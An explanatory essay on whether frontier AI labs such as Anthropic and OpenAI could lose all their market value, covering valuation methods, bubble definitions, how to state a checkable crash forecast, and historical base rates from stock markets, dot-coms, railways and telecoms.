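# Could AI companies' market value fall to zero? How to judge the forecast

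## Market value, bubbles and where AI companies stand

Frontier labs are companies whose main business is building the most capable AI models. The two largest are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. During 2026, investors valued each of them at more than $850 billion. Some critics call those prices a speculative bubble, and some forecast that the shares will end up worthless. These are different claims, because a share can be badly overpriced and still be worth a lot of money, but arguments about an "AI crash" often confuse them.

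### Price and fundamental value

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. The price comes from the latest trades, which involve only a small fraction of those shares. Market value can therefore fall by hundreds of billions of dollars in a day without the company losing any cash.

A company's market value depends on which shares are counted. On 3 December 2026 the Chinese financial outlet 第一财经, in *Anthropic涨超7% 股价创上市以来新高* (2026), put Anthropic's market value at $1.57 trillion. The same day the French site ABC Bourse, in *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026), put it at nearly $2.2 trillion. The share prices behind the two figures were only about two dollars apart, but the share counts were different. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, took both counts from the prospectus, the legal document that accompanies a share sale. About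 13.4 billion shares exist. Employees' options, unvested stock awards, notes that Amazon can convert into shares and a few smaller items could bring the total to about 18.1 billion, which is called the fully diluted count. Either count is defensible, but comparing valuations from two dates requires using the same count for both.

Fundamental value is what a company's future cash payments to its owners are worth today. Money that arrives later is worth less than money in hand, so each year's payment has to shrink according to how far off it is:

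V = C₁/(1+r) + C₂/(1+r)² + C₃/(1+r)³ + …

C₁ is the cash owners receive in the first year, C₂ in the second, and so on, and r is the yearly return investors require. At 5%, about what ten-year US government bonds yielded in early December 2026, a payment of $100 due in ten years is worth $61 today. At 10%, closer to what an investor might want from a risky company, it is worth $39. The required return matters a good deal for AI labs because most of the cash their owners hope for is far in the future.

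Nobody can look up the Cs. In an October instalment of the same series, Cape Fear Advisors showed how much a valuation depends on guessing them. They imagined a buyer who paid $2 trillion for Anthropic, the rumoured price at the time, and assumed that its revenue after 2027 would grow at the pace of Alphabet's best decade. If revenue in 2027 came to about $82 billion, the buyer would earn between 2.2% and 4.5% a year over ten years, less than a government bond pays. If it came to about $193 billion, the return would be between 11.4% and 13.9%. They wrote that six quarters of accounts could not settle which revenue figure to expect. Two careful people can therefore read the same filing and disagree by a very large factor about what the shares are worth.

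Some buyers don't estimate what a company is worth. Index funds buy whatever enters their index. Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) cites an estimate that such funds could buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year. This presumably means 30% of the shares free to trade, since 30% of all shares would be far more than the company sold. Other buyers expect to resell at a higher price. People who think a price is too high can bet against it by borrowing shares and selling them, but that is expensive, and they may run out of money if the price climbs further before it falls. A gap between price and fundamental value can therefore last for years.

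### Why a private valuation is weaker evidence

OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so its "market value" is the figure implied by its latest funding round. In March 2026 that figure was heading for $852 billion after the company raised $122 billion, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A handful of investors negotiate such a price with the company on one date, and people who think it is too high do not invest. The figure then stays the same until the next round, whatever happens in between, so it moves in jumps. Anthropic's went from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, according to Quartz (2026).

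Investors in a funding round also tend to buy a better kind of share than everyone else holds. Suppose a company has 90 million ordinary shares and sells 10 million new ones at $10 each, promising the new investors their money back first if someone buys the company or it closes down. Newspapers multiply $10 by 100 million shares and report a valuation of $1 billion. If a buyer later takes over the company for $200 million, the new investors collect their $100 million first, which leaves $1.11 for each of the other 90 million shares. The ordinary shares were worth less than $10 even at the time of the funding round, because part of the $10 paid for the promise.

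*Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) estimated how much such terms inflate the headline valuations of 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. It used the terms in legal filings to value each class of share separately. The reported valuations averaged 48% above fair value, and 14 were more than double it. In 30% of the companies the latest investors ranked ahead of all others, in 24% they could veto a stock-market listing at a lower price, and in 15% they had a guaranteed return if the company listed. Common shares, which have none of these protections, were overvalued by 56%. At the estimated fair values, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

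The 48% overvaluation probably doesn't apply to the big labs. Forge, a marketplace for private shares, lists Anthropic's May round with an ordinary money-back clause, which covers one times the sum invested. Such a clause adds little to a share's value when the company is worth many times what investors put in, although it would matter a great deal in a collapse. When Anthropic went public in November, its shares sold for more than the May valuation implied, on either share count. The company had grown in the six months between the two prices, so the higher price doesn't prove that the May valuation was fair, but it doesn't suggest a 48% overvaluation either.

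Trades in private shares between funding rounds also give some indication of what the companies are worth. *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 these trades implied values of $1.2 trillion for Anthropic and $908 billion for OpenAI. But almost nobody was willing to sell at those prices, so they are weak evidence too.

### What a bubble is

A bubble is a period when prices are far above fundamental value and buyers keep them there because they expect to resell at even higher prices. Investors who overestimate a company's future profits and hold its shares for those profits are making a mistake that doesn't amount to a bubble. Outsiders have trouble telling this mistake from a bubble because the price looks the same. In November Reuters put Anthropic's valuation at about 40 times its sales over the previous twelve months, which would fit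 either a bubble or a company whose sales are about to multiply.

Suppose a share trades at $100 when the future payments behind it are worth $50 today. Buyers pay $100 because they expect someone to pay $120 next year. When they stop expecting that, the bubble bursts and the price drops to $50. Anyone who bought at $100 has lost half their money. The company continues to operate, but its market value has halved, for example from $1 trillion to $500 billion.

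Prices often overshoot on the way down, so the share might fall to $30 for a while. It would go to zero and stay there only if the payments disappeared, either because the business never earned anything for its owners or because its creditors took everything first. Showing that AI shares cost twice what they are worth makes a good case that they will fall by half, but a forecast of zero needs a separate argument about the business and its debts.

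### Three groups of companies

"AI companies" covers firms with very different exposure to such an outcome.

The frontier labs OpenAI and Anthropic depend wholly on AI because they sell access to their models and have no older business to fall back on. Elon Musk's lab, xAI, is an exception because it merged into the rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. Its investors now also have a stake in a rocket and satellite business.

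The cloud giants, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, build most of the data centres. They also have search advertising, online retail, social networks and office software, all of which made money long before ChatGPT, so they would survive a failure of the labs, though it would hurt them. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Alphabet's Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic and Amazon owns 14.6%, with notes that could raise Amazon's share to 23.6%. Google's stake was worth about $215 billion at the closing price on 3 December. Losing all of it would hurt Alphabet but come nowhere near wiping out its shareholders.

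The last group, chip makers and specialised data-centre firms, varies in how much it depends on AI. CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents out access to them, depends on AI about as much as the labs do. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, now gets most of its sales from them but also makes graphics chips for games. Broadcom and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) have larger businesses outside AI, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC also makes chips for phones. Oracle is hard to classify because it is an old database company that has staked much of its future on building data centres for AI.

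The serious forecast that "AI companies" will go to zero concerns the labs and perhaps firms like CoreWeave. Read literally, it would also cover most of the large companies listed in 财联社's *美股收盘* (2026), a Chinese report on Wall Street's close on 27 November, but hardly anyone means that. The report listed the most prominent US-traded shares in order of market value: Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, TSMC, SpaceX and Meta.

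### Anthropic's listing and the position in early December 2026

No large frontier lab had a traded share price of its own until Anthropic went public in November 2026. On 17 November, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share for 825 million shares. Demand was strong enough that Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a day later and raised the number of shares to 980 million.

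Reports of the amount raised range from $81 billion to almost $120 billion because they count different things. The 980 million shares sold at $83 come to $81.3 billion. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion. Separately, seven business partners (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) bought $26.0 billion of shares at the same price in a private sale. This brought the total to about $119.5 billion before fees, according to the closing statement of Anthropic (2026). About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who were selling, and the rest went to the company.

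Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, during an autumn slide in AI shares that put the S&P 500 on course for its worst November since 2008 (Reuters, *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week*, 2026). They closed that day at just over $97, 17% above the IPO price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The price reached $115.10 during the first day, fell as low as $73.85 by 25 November and closed at a record $121.04 on 3 December, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 (*Anthropic上演大反转*, 2026).

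| 2026 | Share price | Market value on existing shares (13.4bn) | Market value fully diluted (18.1bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | $1.11tn | $1.51tn |
| 19 November, first close | just over $97 | $1.30tn | $1.76tn |
| 25 November, low | $73.85 | $0.99tn | $1.34tn |
| 3 December, record close | $121.04 | $1.62tn | $2.20tn |

Anthropic's prospects probably did not worsen by a third in the first of those two weeks and then improve by more than half in the second. 快科技 attributes part of the swing to the small number of shares free to trade. The public offering covered only about 8% of the existing shares, so modest buying or selling moves the price a long way. A traded price is better evidence than a private valuation because sceptics can trade on their doubts every day, but after only two weeks of trading in so few shares, the price is still rather noisy.

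The day after the record, AI shares fell again. Nvidia lost 7.8% on 4 December and Oracle dropped to its lowest price in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). News that OpenAI's revenue had fallen behind the company's own target helped trigger the sell-off.

### What the two sides believe

Those who expect a collapse think that AI will never earn enough to cover what companies are spending on it. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) describes the worry as whether the technology can produce enough profit and productivity to justify the chips and data centres. The labs have promised to buy computing power for years ahead, and Anthropic's commitments alone come to roughly $800 billion. On this view, the labs can keep those promises only while investors keep supplying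 money, which investors will do only while they expect the shares to rise. Once investors lose confidence, the labs will still owe the money, and creditors will be paid before shareholders. Pessimists also doubt that any lab can keep its customers when rivals sell something similar. Krudy's *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026) reports that Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, called Anthropic's opening valuation too rich and cited unknowns about its "moats" (its defences against competitors) and the size of its market. Hobbs objected to the price but did not predict that it would fall to zero.

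Those who do not expect a collapse point out that Anthropic already has paying customers and a great deal of cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noted from the company's filing that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, before the November listing added well over $100 billion more. He also put its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at plus $3.9 billion, which suggests that it does not depend on each new funding round to keep operating. The figure of $800 billion in commitments also comes from him, and he thinks Anthropic will need still more computing power. Some investors in this group are enthusiastic. *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) reports that ARK, the fund manager Cathie Wood's firm, bought $90.8 million of the shares. The billionaire investor Ken Fisher is more cautious about the price, but his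 advice to wait for a lower one assumes that the company will survive. He told Krudy that people should think twice before buying Anthropic at its listing, because better chances to buy a company's shares often come long after it goes public.

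## Stating the forecast so that it can be checked

The forecast "AI companies will go to zero" can hardly be proved false. If OpenAI fails and Anthropic thrives, the forecaster can point to OpenAI. If both lose 70% of their value, the forecaster can say that "zero" was a figure of speech, and if nothing has happened by 2030, that the crash is still coming. To make the forecast checkable, the forecaster has to specify which companies it covers, how many of them must fail, how much their shareholders must lose, by what date, and who decides whether it came true.

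### The five choices

The forecaster should fix the list of companies on the day of the forecast. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the current AI bubble burst before the next midterm elections* (2025), a question proposed in March 2025, counted a 30% fall in "relevant equities such as Nvidia, Anthropic, etc." as a burst. The "etc." lets the judge pick companies after seeing which ones fell, and Anthropic had no traded shares at the time. The forecast is almost certain to come true somewhere if the list includes every AI start-up, since start-ups often fail, and almost certain to fail if the list is made up of cloud giants. A short list of named labs is the fairest test because critics usually have the labs in mind.

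The odds that at least one AI company is wiped out can be very different from the odds that all of them are. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each have a 5% chance of being wiped out. The chance that at least one is wiped out is then between 5% and 10%, and the chance that both are wiped out is between 0% and 5%, depending on how the two outcomes are correlated.

Ordinary market swings can trigger a low loss threshold. Anthropic's shares fell 36% from their first-day high to their low on 25 November, then set a record high eight days later. Under a 30% threshold, that fall would have counted as a burst bubble. For "zero", a threshold of 99% works better than 100%, because shares in a bankrupt company often trade for pennies until a court cancels them.

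The deadline may matter as much as the threshold. In May 2026, traders on *Will the AI bubble pop by X date?*, a play-money prediction market, gave a 4% chance that it would pop by the end of June, 20% by the end of 2026 and 43% by the end of March 2028. A forecast without a date has an endless deadline, so it can never be shown to be wrong. But a very early deadline is unfair to the pessimist. Anthropic holds more than $200 billion in cash, so a wipe-out by the end of 2027 would take something more unusual than disappointing sales.

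The last choice is who decides whether the forecast came true. Some questions leave this partly to the press. *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028* requires a fall in share prices or funding, and also requires three major financial news outlets to call the event an AI crash or equivalent. One trader on that question was nervous about betting against a crash because a few editors might describe a passing scare as the bubble "finally" popping. Closing prices, court orders and company filings leave less to argue about. Someone still has to rule on unforeseen cases, so the forecast should name a judge in advance.

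### A burst bubble, a severe fall and a wipe-out

In the earlier example, a share fell from $100 to $50 when the bubble burst. For that share, a severe fall starts at $20 and a wipe-out at $1. After falling to $20, it would have to lose 95% of its remaining value to reach $1.

Every share that ends at $1 has also lost at least 50% and at least 80%, so the chance of a wipe-out is a product of three factors:

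P(loss ≥ 99%) = P(loss ≥ 50%) × P(loss ≥ 80%, given ≥ 50%) × P(loss ≥ 99%, given ≥ 80%)

Multiplying invented figures of 60%, 40% and 15% gives 3.6%. So someone can be fairly confident that a price will halve and still think a wipe-out very unlikely. Evidence of overpricing is mostly relevant to the first factor. The last depends on the company's cash and debts and on whether anyone would buy or rescue it.

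Nearly all published questions about an AI bubble concern events milder than a wipe-out. *AI bubble pops in 2026?*, another play-money market, counts a 20% fall as a pop. Accrue's *AI bubble burst by...?* reproduces the rules of a question on Polymarket, where people bet real money. Those rules require three of six events: a 50% fall in Nvidia's shares, a 40% fall in a fund of chip-makers' shares, a 50% fall in the shares of one of five hardware suppliers, the bankruptcy of OpenAI or Anthropic, the acquisition of OpenAI, and a collapse in the rental price of one type of AI chip. Polymarket's traders put the chance of a burst by the end of 2026 at 6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026).

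| Question | What counts | Chance by the end of 2026 | Date of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI bubble pops in 2026?* | 20% fall in seven large technology shares, or 15% fall in the Nasdaq-100 index that the press blames on AI | 45% | December 2025 |
| *Will the AI bubble pop by X date?* | 35% fall within ten trading days in a fund of large technology shares | 20% | May 2026 |
| Polymarket's question, copied by Accrue | Three of the six events | 6% | 10 October 2026 |

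The drop from 45% to 6% is partly due to less of 2026 being left each time, and the play-money markets are small. The events being bet on also differ greatly. The 35% rule would miss a 60% slide spread over a year. Under Polymarket's rules, a slump in chip shares alone could produce a "yes", even if both labs were doing well. None of these odds measures the chance that a lab's shareholders lose everything.

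Writers often forecast a fall to zero when their arguments support only a large fall. *Zero or Hero*, an investor's essay on valuing AI labs, claims in its subtitle that most AI companies are worth zero. It argues that customers leave quickly once a free, openly available model matches a lab's own. But in its example, a lab valued at $20 billion falls back on an infrastructure business worth $2 billion, a loss of 90%. The essay also reduces valuations by a "displacement risk" factor of 0.9 to 1.0 for labs level with or behind open models, and a factor of 0.9 leaves a tenth of the valuation. If the essay is right about customers, its argument supports a severe fall, but a forecast of zero also needs a reason why the remaining tenth would disappear.

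Another shortcut is to judge the whole industry by one company. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, called that company's failure one of the first dominoes of the AI bubble. The chatbot company had burned a lot of cash, earned little and faced heavy legal costs. Checking whether the big labs share those troubles requires looking at their own accounts, and Anthropic's showed positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. "Dominoes" also suggests that one failure causes the next, which seems unlikely here. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put the debts at more than $50 million. Unless they were far higher than that, they were too small to bring down a large lender or supplier.

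### Attempts on the Effective Altruism Forum

A November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum counted any large overpricing as a bubble, even one caused by over-optimistic growth forecasts, and suggested several tests of whether an AI bubble had popped. One was whether the shares of companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Google had fallen by a certain percentage and stayed down for a certain time, but the post left both numbers blank. Other tests were whether five leading news outlets all agreed that the bubble had popped, and whether 90% of financially expert respondents said so in a credible survey. The post's writer later offered a $10 bet that four of the five outlets would declare by 1 January 2031 that the bubble had popped.

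A poll on the forum asked for the probability that the US AI industry was in a bubble that would pop before that date. The question combines two claims, so a low answer could come from someone who sees no bubble or from someone who expects it to last. Answers ran from about 30% to 90%, and respondents had different events in mind. One expected a pop after which everyone would go on using the tools, as happened with the internet. Another saw a bubble among small start-ups that might pop without affecting the big companies. The poll's creator replied that start-ups losing out to bigger rivals would not be a bubble, since the industry's revenue would stay about the same. Even if every news outlet agreed that the bubble had popped, that would not show whether any company's shares were worthless.

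The forum's most careful attempt used revenue. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, agreed that a crash meant at least two of these three things:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

Remmelt staked $5,000 against Marcus's $25,000, so the bet breaks even at a probability of 5,000/30,000, or 16.7%. Remmelt put the chance at about a quarter and Marcus at about 4%. By their own estimates, both could expect to profit, Remmelt by $2,500 on average (0.25 × $25,000 − 0.75 × $5,000) and Marcus by $3,800 (0.96 × $5,000 − 0.04 × $25,000).

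The bet is easy to check, but it doesn't match Remmelt's opinion well. He expected a crash by 2029, and the bet ended in 2026. He also thought the crash would most plausibly hit investment while subscription revenue held up, so he could be right about the crash and still lose $5,000. Remmelt explained in May 2025 that he had first proposed measures of investment, but Marcus wanted to exclude anything that interest rates, tariffs or the wider market could move, so they compromised on revenue. Revenue also has a drawback for a forecast about shareholders, because a company's sales can keep growing while its costs grow faster and its shares become worthless.

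### Hard cases

Character.AI, which lets users chat with invented characters, raised $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company named a buyer for its platform, at just over $32 million in cash and other consideration, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney is to pay another $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Both sales still needed the court's approval, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

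Current shareholders will probably get little or nothing, because creditors are paid first. The two sales bring in about $52 million, but the debts exceed $50 million and the bankruptcy itself costs money. Comparing $32 million with $1 billion gives a fall of 97%, but that calculation ignores what creditors are owed.

The investors who backed Character.AI in 2023 no longer own its shares. Axios' *Google's deal for Character.AI is about fundraising fatigue* (2024) reported that Google hired the founders, licensed the company's models and bought out the venture investors at a valuation of around $2.5 billion. The investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the 2023 price, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. EM360Tech reported that ownership then passed to the employees, who also received a one-off payout. A critic who correctly predicted in 2023 that the company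 would go bankrupt would still have been wrong to predict that its backers would lose everything. A good rule for judging such forecasts therefore tracks whoever held the shares on the forecast date and counts any cash they have received since.

General Motors' business survived its bankruptcy, but its shareholders lost everything. GM filed for bankruptcy on 1 June 2009, and its shares closed that day at 75 cents, according to Kiplinger's *What General Motors' Bankruptcy Means to Investors* (2009). On 10 July a new company bought substantially all of the assets, paying mainly with about a tenth of its own shares, according to the filing *10K 2020FY*. The new company took the GM name, and the old one became Motors Liquidation Company. FINRA warned in *Trading in Motors Liquidation Company (Formerly Known as General Motors Corporation)* that the old shares would not become shares of the new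 GM. The bankruptcy court had already found that "there is nothing for stockholders now", according to SEC (2009) correspondence.

People kept trading the old GM shares anyway. Their price jumped 22% in one day in January 2010 after the new GM's chief executive predicted a profit, though the old shareholders had no claim to it. In April 2010 the shares still traded at 56 cents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Have ‘old’ GM shares lost their fizz for good?* (2010). The bankruptcy plan cancelled them on 31 March 2011, according to FINRA's *Uniform Practice Advisory (UPC # 20-11)* (2011).

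A rule based only on GM's share price, starting on the day it filed for bankruptcy, would have shown a loss of about 25% after ten months, and one based on whether GM still made cars would have shown no failure. The US securities regulator, the SEC, warns that old shares are likely to be cancelled even when a company emerges from bankruptcy. So a cancelled share should count as a total loss whatever happens to the business. The rule also has to allow time for the court process, which took 22 months in GM's case.

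If the $1 billion start-up in the earlier example sold for $100 million, its headline value would have fallen 90%, but the latest investors would get all their money back and the ordinary shareholders would get nothing. The forecast therefore has to specify the class of share. It also has to include a condition on the purchase price. Under Polymarket's rules, for example, a purchase of OpenAI counts as a sign of a burst bubble even if the buyer pays double the last valuation.

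**Heavy dilution** can nearly wipe out existing shareholders even when the company's market value stays well above zero. Suppose a company has 1 billion shares at $100 each and runs into trouble. Rescuers pay $9.9 billion for 99 billion new shares at 10 cents each. The company's market value is now $10 billion, down 90%, but an existing owner who put in no new money has lost 99.9%.

The choice of share count can also decide a bet. In early November 2026, traders on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* were betting on ranges such as $1.25–1.50 trillion and $1.75–2.00 trillion. Anthropic's valuation at its first close falls in the lower range if only existing shares are counted and in the higher range if the fully diluted count is used. Forecasting the value of a single share, adjusted for splits, avoids both problems.

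If a company merges with another, the rule should track whatever its owners received in exchange for their shares. xAI's investors, for example, now hold a stake in SpaceX, and a rule that tracked only xAI's own shares would wrongly count the merger as a wipe-out. But SpaceX's rockets and satellites could keep the new shares valuable even if the AI business became worthless, so the forecast would no longer test the critics' claim. That is a good reason to leave xAI off the list.

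### What a sound forecast contains

The forecaster should state a probability as well as a checkable claim, because "could go to zero" is compatible with any outcome. People can compare and bet on specific probabilities, such as 3% or 40%.

The forecast should include a mechanism, a chain of events that ends with shareholders losing everything. In the mechanism Remmelt offered for his crash, the labs keep losing billions of dollars a year, investors stop funding them, spending on data centres falls, and Nvidia's revenue falls with it. Writing out the steps makes it easier to see which of them might not happen, and whether they would only lower the share price rather than take it to zero.

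Most mechanisms sound plausible when explained well, so it helps to start with a base rate, meaning how often comparable companies have lost all their value, and then adjust for what is special about the company in question. Remmelt and Marcus gave probabilities without a base rate.

Finally, the forecaster should say in advance what evidence would change their estimate of the probability of a collapse. A pessimist might promise to lower it if a lab funds a full year of capital spending from its own operations, and an optimist might promise to raise it if a lab cannot complete a funding round or asks its suppliers for more time to pay. Without such a commitment, a pessimist can treat even good news as proof that the bubble has grown.

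### A model question

*Someone owns one ordinary share of Anthropic at the close of trading on 3 December 2026, and neither sells it nor buys more. Will that person have lost at least 99% of its value on 31 December 2031? Will the same be true of an ordinary share of OpenAI? Will it be true of both?*

1. **Starting value.** For Anthropic, this is the closing price of $121.04. For OpenAI, it is the price per share behind the $852 billion valuation of March 2026.
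2. **What counts.** The judge adds up the value of the share on the end date and everything the owner has received for it, including dividends, cash from a buyer and shares in another company. The judge adjusts for share splits but makes no allowance for dilution.
3. **Threshold.** The answer is "yes" if the total is 1% of the starting value or less, which for Anthropic means $1.21. A total above that but no higher than 20%, or $24.21, goes down as a severe fall. For traded shares, the judge uses the average closing price over the last 20 trading days of 2031.
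4. **Cancelled shares.** If a court cancels the shares and their owners receive nothing, the loss is total, even if the business continues under the same name.
5. **Unfinished bankruptcy.** If a company is in bankruptcy on the end date, the judge ignores the traded price and waits for the court to approve a final plan. If there is none by 31 December 2033, the judge estimates from the court filings what shareholders will receive.
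6. **Unlisted company.** The judge uses the latest sale of shares to outside investors during 2031, corrected for any special terms. If there was no such sale, an independent appraiser values an ordinary share.
7. **Who decides.** The parties name the judge before they state their probabilities. The judge relies on exchange prices, company filings and court orders, and disregards press reports that a bubble has burst.

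The starting value for OpenAI is probably a little too high, because an ordinary share was probably worth less than the price in the funding round. The error is small at this threshold. If the true value was two-thirds of the official figure, a fall to 1% of the official figure would be a real loss of 98.5% rather than 99%.

The five-year period is long enough for high costs and debts to harm the companies, and short enough that the forecasters will probably still be around to account for their estimates.

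## How often companies and booms have ended at zero

The ideal base rate for the model question would be the share of investors in companies like frontier labs who had lost 99% of their money about five years after buying in. Nobody has measured exactly that, but researchers have counted how many listed companies lost everything, how many dot-com start-ups closed and how often prices crashed after a boom. Each count gives a different starting probability.

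### Listed companies

Bessembinder (2018), in *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?*, calculated the return on each of the 25,967 ordinary shares that traded on the main US exchanges between July 1926 and December 2016. The calculation assumes that investors bought each share when it first appeared in the data, reinvested every dividend, and held until the share left the exchange or the period ended. They lost essentially everything on 3,071 shares, or 11.83%. Bessembinder rounded returns to the nearest 5%, so this count probably includes some losses of about 98%, a slightly looser standard than 99%.

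Some of these shares traded for 90 years and half for less than seven and a half, so the 11.83% needs converting before it can answer a five-year question. The data contain 3,575,216 monthly returns, or about 298,000 years of share ownership:

3,071 ÷ 298,000 ≈ 1.03% a year

1 − (1 − 0.0103)⁵ ≈ 5% over five years

This estimate assumes that every share and every year are equally risky, which they aren't. It also measures losses from the price at first listing, so a share that listed at $10, rose to $200 and left the exchange at $2 counts as an 80% loss, although anyone who bought at the top lost 99%. For people who buy after a big rise, the figure is probably somewhat above 5%.

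Most shares that left the exchanges did not lose all their value. Of these shares, 12,560 left through mergers, share exchanges or liquidations, and the median owner had doubled their money. The exchanges removed another 9,187, usually for failing a listing requirement, and the median loss on those was 92%. Shares that lost everything were probably nearly all in this second group and, if so, made up about a third of it. Only 375 shares had a final price of exactly zero.

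*One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder, 2026) extends the data to the end of 2025. The median share lost 6.9% over its lifetime, while the average gain was above 30,000% because a few companies did so well. Half of the $91 trillion that US shares earned beyond what short-term government debt would have paid came from 46 of the 29,081 companies. An investor in a single company could therefore expect a mediocre result, even in a century that was very good for shareholders overall.

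### Start-ups

*Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) followed 788 internet businesses to 2004. All had sent business plans to one American venture-capital firm and had got as far as offering something for sale. In 48% of cases the original service was still on offer in 2004, from either the same company or a buyer, which is a higher share than the dot-com years' reputation suggests.

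About 14% of the start-ups closed each year, close to the rate among car makers in the 1900s and television makers in the early 1950s. Venture-funded start-ups were no more likely to survive than the others. Weak companies probably make up a larger share of the sample than they did of the industry, so the true survival rate may have been higher.

As with General Motors, the survival of a business is a poor guide to what its shareholders received. Goldfarb and colleagues also distinguish survival from investors' returns, and they cite an estimate that a dollar of venture money put into dot-coms between 1995 and 2000 was worth $1.80 at the end of 2001. Almost all of that gain came from a handful of companies funded before 1998.

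### Industries and markets after a steep rise

*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) examines what happens to an industry after its shares soar. It divides the US market into 48 industries and identifies 40 cases from 1928 to 2012 in which an industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the wider market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of those cases the industry then crashed, which the study defines as a fall of at least 40% from any point in the following two years.

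Steeper rises were more likely to end in a crash. Industries that had beaten the market by 50 points crashed 20% of the time, those at 100 points 53% of the time, and those at 150 points 80% of the time. Yet the average return over the two years after a run-up of 100 points was about zero, the same as the market's, because the industries that didn't crash gained another 46% on average. Investors who sold on a correct warning could still miss large gains. Software shares, for example, met the definition in March 1999 and rose another 59% before they peaked.

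In 18 of the 40 US run-ups (45%), the industry later fell by at least half. The worst fall was 75%, so none reached the previous section's 80% threshold for a severe fall, let alone 99%. Outside the US, Greenwood and colleagues found 107 similar run-ups and 53 crashes, and a few sectors fell by more than 80%. These figures are averages across many companies, and individual companies can fall further. Software fell 60% as an industry, but some of its 551 companies went to zero.

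Goetzmann (2015) found much milder odds in *Bubble Investing*, which covers about 40 national stock markets, some from as early as 1900. To avoid counting only the survivors, Goetzmann included markets that wars and revolutions had shut down, recording a 99% loss for each. Markets doubled within three years in 460 cases. Five years later, 10.42% of those markets stood at less than half their boom level, compared with 6.31% of all markets. The markets that had doubled were about twice as likely to have doubled again as to have halved.

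The 53% and the 10% are compatible because they measure different things. Goetzmann studied national markets, which spread their risk over many industries, and checked prices only at the end of the five years, so a market that halved and then recovered does not count. Greenwood and colleagues counted a 40% fall at any point within two years. The 53% is therefore the better starting point for forecasting a crash, and the 10% for forecasting a lasting loss.

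Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, repeated the industry study with data back to 1871 and got nearly the same result. After a boom, another boom and a crash both became more likely, because booming industries are volatile. They warn that there are very few extreme cases for the US market as a whole. The market doubled within three years in 65 of their monthly windows, and ten of those were followed by a complete reversal within five years. Because the windows overlap, one or two historical events may account for all ten.

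### Railways, telecoms and the internet

British railway shares more than doubled between 1843 and the autumn of 1845, while Parliament authorised hundreds of new lines. The builders had underestimated the costs and overestimated the traffic, and by the end of 1849 an index of railway shares had fallen 64%. Whether this was a bubble is disputed. *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012) argues that investors forecast the next few dividends well but not later ones, and that railways were priced in line with other companies after allowing for near-term growth. If so, shareholders lost their money through an honest forecasting error.

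The railways generally did not go to zero, partly because most of their money came from shareholders. Parliament usually limited a company's borrowing to a third of its share capital, so when profits disappointed, few creditors had a claim ahead of the shareholders. In an earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, investors spent about twice what they had planned, but within a few years they were earning above-market returns.

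Telecoms companies borrowed far more. WorldCom, an American long-distance and internet carrier, was worth about $180 billion at its peak in 1999. It filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 with about $41 billion of debt, weeks after admitting that it had disguised billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investment. Its network kept running, but when the company emerged from bankruptcy in 2004 as MCI, it was owned by its creditors and the old shareholders got nothing.

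WorldCom's fraud makes it an imperfect precedent, but other network builders failed too. WorldCom, Global Crossing, Williams Communications, 360networks, Qwest and Level 3 all spent heavily on new long-distance fibre in the late 1990s. The first four went bankrupt and left their shareholders with nothing or almost nothing. Qwest and Level 3 survived but lost more than 95% of their value. The four bankruptcies all came between June 2001 and July 2002. That timing matters for the part of the model question about both labs, because companies that have made the same bet on demand tend to fail together.

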